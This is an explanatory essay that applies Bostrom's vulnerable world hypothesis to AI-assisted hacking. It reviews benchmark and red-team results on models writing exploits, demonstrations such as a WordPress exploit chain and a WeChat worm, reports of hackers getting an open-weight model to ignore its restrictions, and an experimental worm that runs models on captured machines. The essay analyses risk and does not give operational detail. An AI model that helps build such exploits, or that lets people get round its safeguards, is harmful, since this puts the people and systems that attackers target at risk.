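# Could AI Make Catastrophic Cyberattack Capability Cheap? The Vulnerable World Hypothesis Applied to Hacking

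## What is the vulnerable world hypothesis, and what would a cyber "black ball" have to do?

The vulnerable world hypothesis is the claim that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless policing and global governance first become far stronger. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), drew his examples mostly from nuclear physics, biology and climate. AI models can now find mistakes in software and turn them into attacks, which raises the question of whether cheap hacking might be an invention of the kind he had in mind. His definition requires much more than a dangerous technology.

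### The urn and the easy bomb

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and gray ones do moderate harm or bring mixed results. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than wise policy. People keep inventing new technologies and have no way to uninvent them.

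Bostrom's main illustration starts in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, the process behind both reactors and bombs. Building a bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard and expensive to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough.

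Szilard would have tried to keep the discovery secret and failed. To persuade other physicists to stop publishing, he has to tell them why, which spreads the secret. If he gives no reason, few will listen. Suppose he and Albert Einstein convince President Roosevelt to ban nuclear physics. The ban puts physicists out of work and leaves them guessing at the reason. Some guess correctly, and some of those talk, to impress a colleague or to protest the ban. Even if nobody in America talks, scientists abroad make the same discovery on their own.

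Banning the ingredients would work no better. Civilization cannot do without metal. A government could outlaw glass and seize batteries, but glass shards would remain scattered for decades and some people would hide their stocks. Meanwhile, extortionists, nihilists and curious people would be destroying cities. In the version Bostrom calls optimistic, people abandon the cities and give up electricity, and the state enforces its bans with paid informants, police raids on homes, constant monitoring and execution on the spot. In the pessimistic version, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can build another bomb.

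The story matters because a fact of physics kept the world out of this situation, and no policy available at the time would have done so. It is not evidence that such a technology exists.

### What the hypothesis says

Stated precisely, the hypothesis runs as follows. If technological development continues, humanity will at some point attain a set of capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization has, to a sufficient degree, left what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition is the present world order, and he describes it by three features:

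1. States have limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something that more than 99% of the population strongly opposes.
2. The world has limited capacity for global governance. No reliable mechanism solves coordination problems between states, least of all where vital security interests are at stake.
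3. Motives vary widely. Many people and states act largely from self-interest, and a few actors, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

The threshold for "devastation" is the death of at least 15% of the world's people, or a fall of more than 50% in world GDP that lasts for over a decade. At today's population, 15% is more than 1.2 billion people. Bostrom notes that, as a share of humanity, this is more than double the combined toll of both world wars and the Spanish flu. The fall in GDP would also be unprecedented. In the Great Depression, world GDP fell by an estimated 15% or less and mostly recovered within a few years. Bostrom set the threshold below extinction because he is asking what would justify drastic changes in government, and a disaster on this scale would already be bad enough.

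Bostrom sorts vulnerabilities into four types. Type-1, or "easy nukes", is a technology so destructive and easy to use that the "apocalyptic residual", the small number of people willing to destroy civilization even if it harms them too, makes devastation extremely likely. In Type-2a, or "safe first strike", a few powerful actors, typically states, can devastate civilization and have incentives to do it. This could happen if a country could escape retaliation by launching its nuclear missiles first. In Type-2b, or "worse global warming", a great many actors each benefit from doing something slightly damaging, and the combined damage is devastating. In Type-0, a technology causes devastation by accident because nobody spots a hidden risk in time, such as a physics experiment that converts the planet into an exotic form of matter.

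Cheap hacking looks most like Type-1, since the worry is that a destructive power passes from a few expert organizations to almost anyone.

### Ease against destructiveness

In Bostrom's account of Type-1, ease can make up for limited destructiveness, and the reverse. A weapon that almost anyone could make would qualify even if each use did only moderate harm, while one that took more effort would have to do far more damage. He compares two cases that require the same effort. In "moderately easy nukes", five semi-skilled people work for a year to build one bulky bomb of a few kilotons. A rich terrorist group would become much more dangerous, but most cities would probably survive, and he thinks this case might fall short of a civilizational vulnerability. In "moderately easy bio-doom", five such people spend a year making a biological agent that can kill billions in a single release, which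 clearly qualifies. He expects that some group would succeed within a few years, and notes that Al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo both sought nuclear and biological weapons.

Bostrom gives no formula, but a short one captures the reasoning. Let *N* be the number of people or groups able to mount an attack, *w* the share of them willing to, and *s* the chance that an attempt succeeds. The expected number of successes is then

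$$K = N \times w \times s$$

and a Type-1 vulnerability exists when *K* comfortably exceeds the number of successes that devastation requires. For bio-doom that number is one. If attacks are independent of each other, the chance of at least one success is 1 − e^(−K), which already reaches 95% when *K* is 3. For easy nukes the requirement is hundreds of ruined cities. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to an undeterrable residual, which in a world of eight billion makes over 8,000 people. If nearly all of them could build the bomb, hundreds of lost cities would be the likely result. These attackers would not need to know of each other or agree on anything, so police could not stop them by breaking up a conspiracy.

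### How a vulnerability closes

A vulnerability opens when someone discovers the dangerous capability. It closes when protection becomes reasonably affordable, or when people lose the ability to produce the weapon. If neither happens, the world stays vulnerable permanently. Even so, the hypothesis does not imply doom, because a society can "stabilize" an open vulnerability by changing the conditions that make it deadly. Bostrom lists four routes:

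- restrict technological development;
- change the population of actors, so that it no longer contains the full human range of motives;
- establish extremely effective preventive policing;
- establish effective global governance.

He expects little from a general halt to technology, which would be close to impossible and ruinous if it worked. He favors a narrower policy, "differential technological development", which slows dangerous inventions and speeds up protective ones. This policy cannot help for long where protection is inherently much harder than attack.

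Changing people's motives also does little. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual might cut Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10%, since nobody knows whether a given black ball would need one attacker or many thousands. The estimate follows if the required number could lie anywhere across three to six orders of magnitude, with each order equally likely. Halving the residual then prevents catastrophe only if the required number falls within one particular factor of two, which is about 0.3 of an order of magnitude, or 5 to 10% of the range.

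That leaves policing and governance. Bostrom sketches a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI checks the recordings, and officers step in when something looks suspicious. He estimates that it would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world GDP. He argues that the hypothesis gives one reason in favor of such powers, to be weighed against the reasons on the other side, but he does not recommend building the Panopticon. He also leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, although he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

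### Objections

The economist Robin Hanson, in a 2018 reply also titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, doubted that the world is drifting toward easy nukes. People often warn that small groups can do more and more damage with guns, germs, planes or computer hacking, but he had yet to see data showing such a trend for any of these. He cited the technology writer Kevin Kelly, who said in 2012 that a person working alone can kill no more people than one could 200 or 2,000 years ago. He also cited Anders Sandberg, who studies catastrophic risks. Sandberg had compared weapons by lethality per dollar and found the AK-47 rifle roughly level with nuclear bombs, which also need large support teams. Sandberg saw no strong trend in the damage that small actors do.

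Bostrom's argument survives this because it requires only one black ball, not a trend. Past experience can also be a poor guide to the next draw. Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, recalls that Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry and knew the navy's weapons well, predicted that the atomic bomb would never go off. But Hanson's complaint is strong when someone names a particular technology. Hacking leaves records of attacks, costs and losses, so anyone who says it is becoming a weapon of mass destruction should be able to point to them.

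Hanson also objected to the remedy. Bostrom says almost nothing about the downsides of strong governance because he considers them well known. Hanson replied that a paper that looks for new benefits of government should also look for new dangers, and that extreme, unlikely scenarios are a bad basis for policy. In a later post, *Beware Competent World Govt*, he worried that a world government might rot, commit civilizational suicide or forbid the settlement of space. Bostrom acknowledges some of these risks in his paper, granting that a world government would be a single point of failure and that a pernicious ideology that gained control of it might stay in power permanently.

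Others think surveillance could increase the threat it is meant to reduce. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković argues that growing surveillance may slide into totalitarianism, which radicalizes people and so enlarges the apocalyptic residual. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, a scientist who invites an alien invasion after Red Guards beat her father to death. A novel is weak evidence for a claim about the size of that group. Bostrom's arithmetic also weakens the argument somewhat, because if halving the residual barely lowers the risk, doubling it should barely raise it.

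The danger of totalitarianism is harder to answer. The essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* observes that states have come closer to Bostrom's threshold than anyone else, and cites the Mongol conquests, which may have killed over 10% of the world's people. Bostrom replies that a vulnerability might open within days, while a surveillance system takes years to build, so a government may have to build one beforehand and keep it on standby. Several independent parties could hold the keys, and a system designed carefully in calm times might forestall a worse one built by a frightened government in a crisis. He calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and admits that it is a gamble. These arguments concern what people should do about a black ball, not whether one exists.

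The same essay offers a more hopeful alternative, which is that most dangerous technologies have a technological antidote and faster progress brings it sooner. This has to be assessed separately for each technology, and software is a promising case.

### From bombs to software

A software flaw is a mistake in code that an attacker can use. Security specialists usually call it a "vulnerability", which is confusing here because Bostrom uses that word for something far larger. An exploit is a working method or program that turns a flaw into access or damage. The think tank IAPS compares it to a crowbar in *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*. Finding a flaw and building an exploit for it are separate tasks, as the cybersecurity scholar Ben Buchanan explains in ChinaTalk's *Mythos and National Power*, and until recently both took skilled people a lot of time. A patch changes the code to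 remove the flaw, but it protects only the machines where someone has installed it. A worm is malicious software that copies itself from machine to machine, so one release can reach computers its author never chose.

Uplift is how much AI adds to what an attacker could do without it. Phishing, which means sending fake messages to trick people into opening a file or giving up a password, is a common example. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* cites a Microsoft finding that people are 4.5 times more likely to click on AI-generated phishing emails than on traditional ones. This is considerable uplift, but it is still very far from catastrophic.

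Software resembles the easy bomb in some ways. Computers, like glass, are common, and a finished exploit costs nothing to copy. But the bomb would work on any city, whereas an exploit works only on machines that run the flawed code and lack the patch. Nielsen argues that a technology's danger never depends on the laws of nature alone, using the example of a germ, whose ability to cause a pandemic depends partly on the immune systems of those exposed.

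### What a cyber black ball would have to do

A cyber black ball would have to be widely available, so that people outside governments and expert teams could get it and use it without rare skill, much money or anyone's permission. How many such people it would take to cause a catastrophe depends on the damage each could do. If only a handful of states could mount the attack, the danger might still be grave, but it would be a Type-2a vulnerability.

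The damage would have to reach Bostrom's threshold, in one attack or in many uncoordinated ones. For hacking, the requirement that the fall in GDP last more than a decade matters as much as the 50% figure. An attack that stopped the world's banks for a month would be a historic disaster, but it would not count if the economy then recovered, unless it also killed enough people to meet the death-toll criterion.

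A cyber black ball would require enough people willing to cause catastrophic damage. In an endnote, Bostrom says malicious hackers share motives with the bombers in his story, including extortion, ideology and curiosity. He adds that far fewer people would use a nuclear weapon than take part in today's hacking, because hacking does much less harm. The present number of cybercriminals is therefore a poor estimate of *w*. Ransom gangs, for example, need victims who can pay and a working banking system, so they have reason to avoid a catastrophe. But a worm can spread well beyond what its author intended, so it might cause one anyway.

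Finally, defense would have to keep failing. If engineers can fix a flaw within weeks, attackers have only a short time to exploit it. A black ball would have to either do its damage in that time or provide new flaws to exploit faster than defenders can fix them. Bostrom asks what would happen by default, and his default excludes only extraordinary policing and global governance. It still includes software companies that fix their code and customers who install the patches, so attackers would have to overcome those defenses.

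## How cheap and widely available has AI made hacking?

Until early 2026, AI models were much better at finding software flaws than at building exploits for them, so people who could not build exploits themselves gained little.

In March 2026, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, measured the gap between finding software flaws and exploiting them. Its researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 to turn flaws it had found in the Firefox web browser into attacks. After several hundred attempts and about $4,000, they had two crude exploits that worked only in the test environment. Finding a flaw had cost roughly a tenth as much as exploiting one.

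Two results suggested that the gap would close. Heelan (2026), in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, got a working exploit from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in just over three hours, for about $150. His target was a small program for running JavaScript, the language of web pages, and he warned that the equivalent parts of Chrome and Firefox are at least ten times more complex. *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* (The Decoder, 2026) reports results from Lyptus Research, which measured hacking tasks by how long they take a human. Models could complete tasks of about three hours, and that length had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. One model went from three hours to more than ten when the researchers let it process five times as much text, so the results depended partly on how much the user was willing to spend.

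### Claude Mythos

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) repeated the Firefox experiment with it in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* and got 181 working exploits. They also ran it on about a thousand open-source projects, where it took full control of ten fully patched programs. In May, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) added results from two new academic benchmarks, ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

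| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox: working exploits in several hundred attempts | 2 | 181 |
| Open-source projects: programs fully taken over, from about 7,000 starting points | 0 | 10 |
| ExploitBench: flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine that let the model run its own code, out of 41 | 0 | 21 |
| ExploitGym: flaws exploited as intended within two hours, out of 898 | 15 | 157 |

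The two benchmarks are easier than a real attack, because the testers tell the model which flaw to exploit and vendors have already fixed all the flaws used. The testers also switched off some standard defenses in the ExploitGym runs. But Opus 4.6 had the same advantages and did far worse.

Anthropic did not train Mythos specifically to hack. Carlini and colleagues attribute the skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working without supervision. If they are right, any company that builds a good enough programming model will also have built a capable hacking model, even if it didn't intend to.

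Mythos was cheap by the standards of professional security work. It found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash machines remotely. The run that found the flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. The full search of a thousand runs cost just under $20,000 and also produced several dozen other findings. In another test, Mythos combined known flaws in Linux, the system on most of the world's servers, into an exploit that gave an ordinary user complete control of the machine. This took less than a day and cost less than $2,000.

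Mythos also had limits that matter for judging the risk of a catastrophe. It found flaws in the core of Linux that an attacker could trigger over a network, but after several thousand scans it had not exploited any of them, because Linux has several layers of defense. Its working Linux exploits required the attacker to already have access to the machine.

Anthropic decided not to sell Mythos Preview to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) limited access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. The company feared that such capabilities would soon reach people with no commitment to using them safely, and it wanted to give defenders a head start. At the announcement, more than 99% of the flaws Mythos had found were still unpatched. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos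 model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI was planning a similarly restricted release. By October, Anthropic was offering three tiers of access to a later version, Mythos 5.1, for security professionals who passed its checks.

### What outside researchers built

Calif, a security company in Palo Alto, had shown that the weaker Opus 4.6 could write a working exploit with human help. On March 26, 2026, the makers of FreeBSD, another operating system, announced a flaw that Anthropic's Nicholas Carlini had found using Claude. Three days later, Calif's researchers asked Claude to write an exploit for it. Calif's *MAD Bugs* (2026) reports that this took about eight hours, of which Claude worked for four. The exploit gave an attacker complete control of a FreeBSD server over the network.

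The researchers typed 44 prompts. Many were casual and misspelled, but others show that they knew how to write exploits. They told Claude to check its work with a debugger, pointed it to an earlier exploit as a model, and rejected approaches that would not work in a real attack. FreeBSD was also easier to attack because it lacked two defenses that are standard on modern Linux. Mythos found and exploited the same flaw with no human help after the initial request, so one reader's comment that AI had reached the level of exploit development in the 1990s was too dismissive even when it was made.

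WordPress, which runs an estimated 500 million websites, was a much harder target. Nobody had found a comparable flaw in its core for nearly a decade. In July 2026 Adam Kues, a researcher at the security company Searchlight Cyber, gave WordPress's source code to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, with instructions adapted from a prompt that OpenAI had published for a mathematical problem. The model found a way for an anonymous visitor to read a site's database and then, after about four more hours, a way to run any code on the server. Searchlight Cyber's *Exploit brokers pay $500,000 for a WordPress RCE* (2026) reports that the whole job took roughly ten hours and cost about $25, half of one week's allowance on a $200 subscription.

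The $500,000 in the title is what brokers pay for this kind of exploit, 20,000 times the $25 Kues spent. That ratio exaggerates how far costs have fallen, because the brokers' price reflects scarcity, while the $25 covers a single successful attempt and none of Kues's time. He knew from experience that a model's reported success sometimes depends on an unrealistic setup, so he ruled that out in his instructions and tested the result on a real installation. He then spent another day working out what the model had done. Still, even if 99 such attempts failed for every success, the computing would cost only $2,500 per exploit.

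In September, Calif demonstrated a worm that spreads through calls on WeChat, the messaging app used by virtually everyone in China. WeWorm is "zero-click", meaning the victim does not have to do anything. It takes over the victim's account while the phone is still ringing, then calls the victim's friends and does the same to them. *WeWorm* (2026) says that Calif's team, working with AI, found the flaw and wrote the first exploit in about two days, then built the worm in another week. Calif estimates that this work used to take a larger team months. The humans chose the target and worked out how to test the worm safely. Calif did not publish the model's name or the cost.

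WeWorm could reach a phone only from an account on the phone owner's friend list. This slows an attacker but does not stop a worm, because each account it takes over gives it another friend list. Calif reported the flaw to WeChat's owner, Tencent, in July, and Tencent had blocked the exploit for all users by August 28. According to The Next Web's *Researchers used AI to build a WeChat worm*, Tencent has no reason to believe the flaw affected any users.

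### Experts, novices and criminals

Professionals produced all of these exploits, and AI mostly helped them work faster. Calif's *The WordPress Chain Massacre* describes the next stage of an attack on a WordPress site, going from running code inside the site to controlling the whole server. A skilled operator would usually need a few weeks to prepare this, but Calif's team did it in under an hour with OpenAI's Codex. Professional testers also told Anthropic that some exploits Mythos wrote in hours would have taken them weeks.

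There is less evidence about novices. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos for an exploit in the evening and had a complete, working one the next morning. But they were software engineers at a leading AI company, using a model the public could not buy, so they are poor stand-ins for a teenager or a small-time extortionist. None of these cases included a comparison group of novices attempting the same tasks without the model, as a controlled uplift study would.

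Older models needed a lot of supervision. In Hacktron's *I let Claude Opus to write me a Chrome exploit*, a security researcher chose the chat app Discord as a target because it contained a copy of Chrome nine major versions out of date. The researcher "ran out of patience hand-holding Opus" and skipped better-protected apps. A novice would have been stuck much earlier. Mythos needed only a paragraph of instructions for many of its exploits, and the user's skill matters much less when a model can work alone from such a short request. Novices will therefore probably gain more than experts from each further improvement, although they may still struggle to choose a worthwhile target or to tell a real exploit from a false claim.

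Criminals are interested in using AI for hacking. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) quotes a security consultant who saw hackers on Russian-language forums discussing how easily they could get GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, to ignore its restrictions. In August, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that, according to researchers at the security company Dream, someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

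The WordPress flaw shows how quickly a discovery can reach people who did not make it. WordPress released its fix on July 17, and working exploits were public within hours. Tenable's *wp2shell CVE-2026-63030 CVE-2026-60137 frequently asked questions* (2026) notes that observers attributed this speed to AI tools, which help people work backward from a fix to the flaw. Attacks had begun by July 20. Many were unsophisticated. Ullrich (2026), in *WordPress Exploitation Underway (CVE-2026-63030)*, found that the attempts on his decoy servers only checked for the flaw. These reports show that attackers use AI, but not how much more damage it has let them do.

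### How far behind are the models anyone can download?

OpenAI and Anthropic can monitor their customers, block dangerous requests and close accounts. Developers can't do this once people download an open-weight model and run it themselves. Users can remove the model's safeguards, and the developer can't recall it. The time open-weight models take to catch up with the best closed models therefore roughly measures how long restrictions on the closed models can help.

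The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), estimated that leading open-weight models trail the frontier in hacking ability by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The strongest open-weight model it tested was GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. On short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. CAISI (2026), the US government's equivalent of AISI, also judged GLM-5.2 to be level with Opus 4.6 at hacking, and found that the model's safeguards allow it to help develop exploits.

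Open-weight models are also cheaper. One attempt at AISI's simulated attack cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, though DeepSeek's model did not get as far through the attack.

In October the research group Epoch AI estimated the lag at six to seven months. By then the leader was Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also describes an experiment in which GLM-5.3 built working exploits for six Firefox releases at roughly $1,000 each. It started from security fixes that Mozilla, Firefox's maker, had published but not yet delivered to users, and the exploits required one click from the victim. In March, Anthropic had paid about $2,000 each for two crude Firefox exploits that worked only in a test environment. The tasks differed because GLM-5.3 had the fixes to work from, but seven months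 later a model that anyone can download was producing better exploits for about half the price.

If the lag stays at six or seven months, open-weight models should reach the level of Mythos Preview around October or November 2026. Cheng and colleagues predicted in May that models of this level would be widely available within six to twelve months, or between November 2026 and May 2027. AISI cautioned that it could not predict from its estimate whether open-weight models would make a jump as large as Mythos's.

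Some developers have tried to slow this down. Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights because of the hacking risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Another Chinese company, Moonshot, removed cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing its weights in November. This reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The previous model had scored 33%, so the removal undid about a sixth of the improvement. The small reduction supports Anthropic's view that hacking skill comes mostly from general ability. A company that wanted to remove that skill entirely would probably have to make its model worse at programming, which is what most customers are paying for.

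A model that anyone can download may still be too large to run on a home computer. Maier, in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), takes that model to be based on its predecessor, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte each, those parameters need 1.4 terabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. But an attacker can rent the hardware or take over other people's machines. Fortune's *A new AI powered computer worm* (2026) describes a research worm that ran open-weight models on the machines it had already captured and used them to plan its next attacks. In 15 trials on a simulated network of 33 machines, it broke into nearly three-quarters of them on average within a week, with no human involvement.

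### How near is this to "easy"?

Bostrom's "moderately easy" weapon would take five semi-skilled people a year to make. Some serious exploits now take much less time and money. One researcher needed about ten hours and $25 for a WordPress exploit, and a small company built a WeChat worm in a little over a week. It is less certain that semi-skilled people could do the same, but it is plausible with the best closed models. If downloadable models stay as far behind closed ones as they are now, it should become plausible with them by about the middle of 2027. If semi-skilled people could build such exploits, *N*, the number of people able to mount an attack, would rise in the formula *K* = *N* × *w* × *s*.

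Safeguards on closed models make hacking harder, but some models are stricter than others. One commenter on Calif's FreeBSD post had asked Claude for the same exploit and was refused. Techzine's *GPT-5.6 Sol discovered a wp2shell exploit in ten hours* notes that OpenAI's model allows broader security work than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Attackers can choose the most permissive model, so the strictest company's rules provide little protection by themselves.

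Defended networks are harder to attack than source code on a researcher's own computer. In April, Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* reported AISI's finding that Mythos could not reliably attack hardened networks on its own. A month later, ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reported that a newer version had completed both of AISI's simulated attacks, one in 6 of 10 attempts and the other in 3 of 10. But AISI's simulations have no security staff trying to stop the intruder and no penalty for setting off alarms. A real attacker has to deal with both, and also needs a reachable target that runs the flawed software.

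The largest remaining barrier is the difficulty of turning access into damage. Anyone who could build Bostrom's bomb could destroy a city with it, but an exploit for WordPress gives an attacker control of a web server, and WeWorm gives them somebody's messages and contacts. To kill people or stop an economy, an attacker would need to reach systems that lives and production depend on, know how to make those systems fail, and keep them from recovering.

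## How much damage could widely available hacking capability do?

The most costly cyberattacks so far were probably the worms WannaCry and NotPetya, both from 2017. North Korean hackers created WannaCry, which encrypted files on about 230,000 computers and demanded a ransom. NotPetya, which Russia aimed at Ukraine, looked like ransomware but gave its victims no way to recover their data. It reached foreign companies, including the shipping line Maersk, through their Ukrainian offices. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) estimate that WannaCry did about $1 billion of damage and NotPetya about $10 billion. Their study, written for the AI policy research organization GovAI, is one of the few published attempts to estimate how much harm AI's hacking skill could do.

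Both figures are rough. The NotPetya estimate rests mainly on an academic paper that counted $1.8 billion in losses at eight firms hit by the worm and $7.3 billion in lost revenue further down their supply chains. It left out Ukrainian companies, although Ukraine had about three-quarters of the infections. A second method, which scales up a Ukrainian minister's claim about the national cost, gives only $2.6 billion.

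### Why elite exploits are the bottleneck

Both worms relied on stolen tools. The US National Security Agency (NSA) had built an exploit called EternalBlue, reportedly after its analysts spent nearly a year finding the flaw and writing the code. A group called the Shadow Brokers published it in April 2017. WannaCry followed within a month and NotPetya in late June. WannaCry and NotPetya are the only major worms since 2009 in the dataset that Halstead and Righetti use.

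The authors call an exploit "elite" if it spreads without any action by the victim, lets the attacker run code remotely, gives at least an administrator's control of the machine, and works on more than 10 million systems. EternalBlue is an example. They conclude that making an elite exploit is the main obstacle to a destructive worm, because such worms appeared only when someone gave these exploits away.

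Two cases are limited evidence, but they also suggest that building a worm around an exploit is difficult. EternalBlue was publicly available, yet no lone hacker turned it into a comparable worm before most people had installed the patch. States built both worms, and WannaCry's code was still full of mistakes. If an AI could write only the exploit, attackers would therefore still have to build the rest of the worm themselves. It seems unlikely that an AI would have this limitation, since the rest is mostly ordinary programming.

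### What the study estimates

Halstead and Righetti ask what would happen if AI enabled 25% of moderately skilled lone hackers to develop an elite exploit within three months of full-time work. They assume that the model is open-weight and has no safeguards. Their risk model sorts attackers into five classes, from hobbyists to the most capable states. For each class *i* it multiplies *C*, the chance that its members are able to launch a destructive worm, by *W*, the chance that at least one of them would be willing to within a year. The chance of at least one attack is then

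$$P = 1 - \prod_i (1 - C_i W_i)$$

and multiplying *P* by the damage from a major worm gives the expected loss. The authors' central estimates, with no further progress in AI, make *P* about 4% a year, nearly all of it from states.

With the uplift, the model adds roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year in expected damage from the first major worm. A collaboration with the Forecasting Research Institute also sought direct estimates from cybersecurity experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments.

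| Median estimate for 2026 | Without uplift | With uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion in damage: experts | about 12% | 41% |
| The same: superforecasters | about 5% | 15% |
| Expected damage from all destructive worms: experts | $15 billion | $67 billion |
| The same: superforecasters | $10 billion | $33 billion |

Individually, these numbers deserve little confidence. The survey had 21 respondents in its first wave, only eight of them experts, and 17 in its second, only four of them experts. The experts were a convenience sample, and the risk model's uncertainty range spans a factor of ten to a hundred. The paper also describes the respondents' totals without uplift as implausible, because the record since 2009 suggests about $1 billion a year. The two- to fivefold increase is probably more informative than the dollar amounts.

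The survey ran from July 2025 to January 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos. According to the study's summary, the median expert expected AI to provide this much uplift in 2031 and the median superforecaster in 2029. The researchers now say that both forecasts "appear conservative". They do not think AI provides this much uplift yet, but find it hard to rule out that an open-weight model as capable as Mythos would.

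The model may also understate the number of attackers. It treats everyone in a class as equally able, so a capability of 2% means a 2% chance that the whole class can launch the attack. If ability varies from person to person, 2% of the class could do it. The survey suggests that there are 10,000 to 100,000 moderately skilled lone hackers. If a quarter of them could make an elite exploit, and 8% of those could also build the worm (Halstead and Righetti's estimate for the remaining work), then 200 to 2,000 people could launch such a worm. Halstead and Righetti concede in a footnote that the model perhaps should have included the number of actors separately.

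### From a bad worm to Bostrom's threshold

Both 2017 worms could have been much worse. WannaCry largely stopped after seven hours, when a security researcher triggered a kill switch in its code. Until then, infections had doubled about every 1.2 hours. At that rate, the worm would have reached all 400 million or so computers running the older versions of Windows in another 13 hours, if none of them had the patch. At the same cost per machine, the damage would have been $3.9 trillion.

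Halstead and Righetti think that figure is far too high. Defenders would have disconnected machines, the worm would have run short of new targets, and a company that has already shut down loses little more when its remaining computers fail. The insurer Lloyd's estimated losses of $85 billion to $193 billion in scenarios for a similar worm. Halstead and Righetti estimate about $100 billion for a worst-case version of the 2017 worms, and use $150 billion as a rough upper bound for a worm today.

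World GDP is roughly $120 trillion a year, so Bostrom's threshold requires a loss of about $60 trillion a year for more than a decade. Causing that loss would take about 600 worst-case worms a year, or one every 15 hours. Even if each worm did $3.9 trillion of damage, an estimate the paper rejects, it would take about 15 a year. The attackers would also have to keep finding computers to destroy while their victims were still rebuilding from the last attack.

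Damage and lost GDP are different quantities, so this comparison gives only a sense of scale. GDP measures what an economy produces in a year. When a company replaces its wiped computers, the bill counts as damage, but making the new computers adds to GDP. A sale that a company loses because of a worm may go to a competitor or happen a month later. Damage estimates based on revenue also count some losses twice, since the price of a finished product includes the price of its parts. For these reasons, $100 billion of damage would usually reduce GDP by less than $100 billion. But GDP can also fall by more than the damage. A power station that attackers switch off may cost almost nothing to restart, while every business that depends on it stops producing.

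### What could break the arithmetic

The GovAI study leaves out attacks that cause physical damage or harm people's health, as well as worms that rewrite themselves after release. Hacking could therefore do more damage than the study's worst case.

The record of cyberattacks on physical systems is reassuring so far. Joshua Saxe, who led technical work on AI security at Meta, told ChinaTalk that national militaries have mostly been disappointed by the physical effects they can achieve through hacking. He gave the example of Russian hackers who cut power to a couple of hundred thousand Ukrainians for four hours, until the operators switched to manual control and restored it. Many physical systems have a similar fallback.

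Saxe wonders what would happen if AI agents did this in a hundred places at once, during an invasion. Multiplying the outage by a hundred gives about 20 million people without power for four hours. That could matter a great deal in a war, but it would affect a quarter of 1% of the world's population. Simultaneous attacks do much more damage than the same attacks would do separately when the repairs depend on each other. For instance, power companies need working telephone networks to coordinate a restart, and those networks need power. The operators of a hundred damaged grids might also compete for the same few specialists and spare parts.

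Destroying equipment could prolong an outage, but it is a different task from breaking into a computer. The best-known example is Stuxnet, a worm that the United States and Israel used to damage centrifuges in Iran's nuclear program. Halstead and Righetti cite a report that the whole operation, including spies and tests on mock centrifuges, cost $1 billion to $2 billion. It may have delayed Iran by several months. The code cost at most tens of millions, so an AI that wrote it for free would have saved little of the total.

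Lost data can be as hard to replace as machinery. NotPetya came close to wiping all of Maersk's data, and one crucial backup survived only because a blackout in Ghana had taken it offline. If a similar attack on banks destroyed their backups too, it could stop payments for much longer than an ordinary outage, because nobody could prove who owned what. Banks have strong reasons to keep several separate copies, but Maersk did too, so those reasons don't guarantee that a backup would survive.

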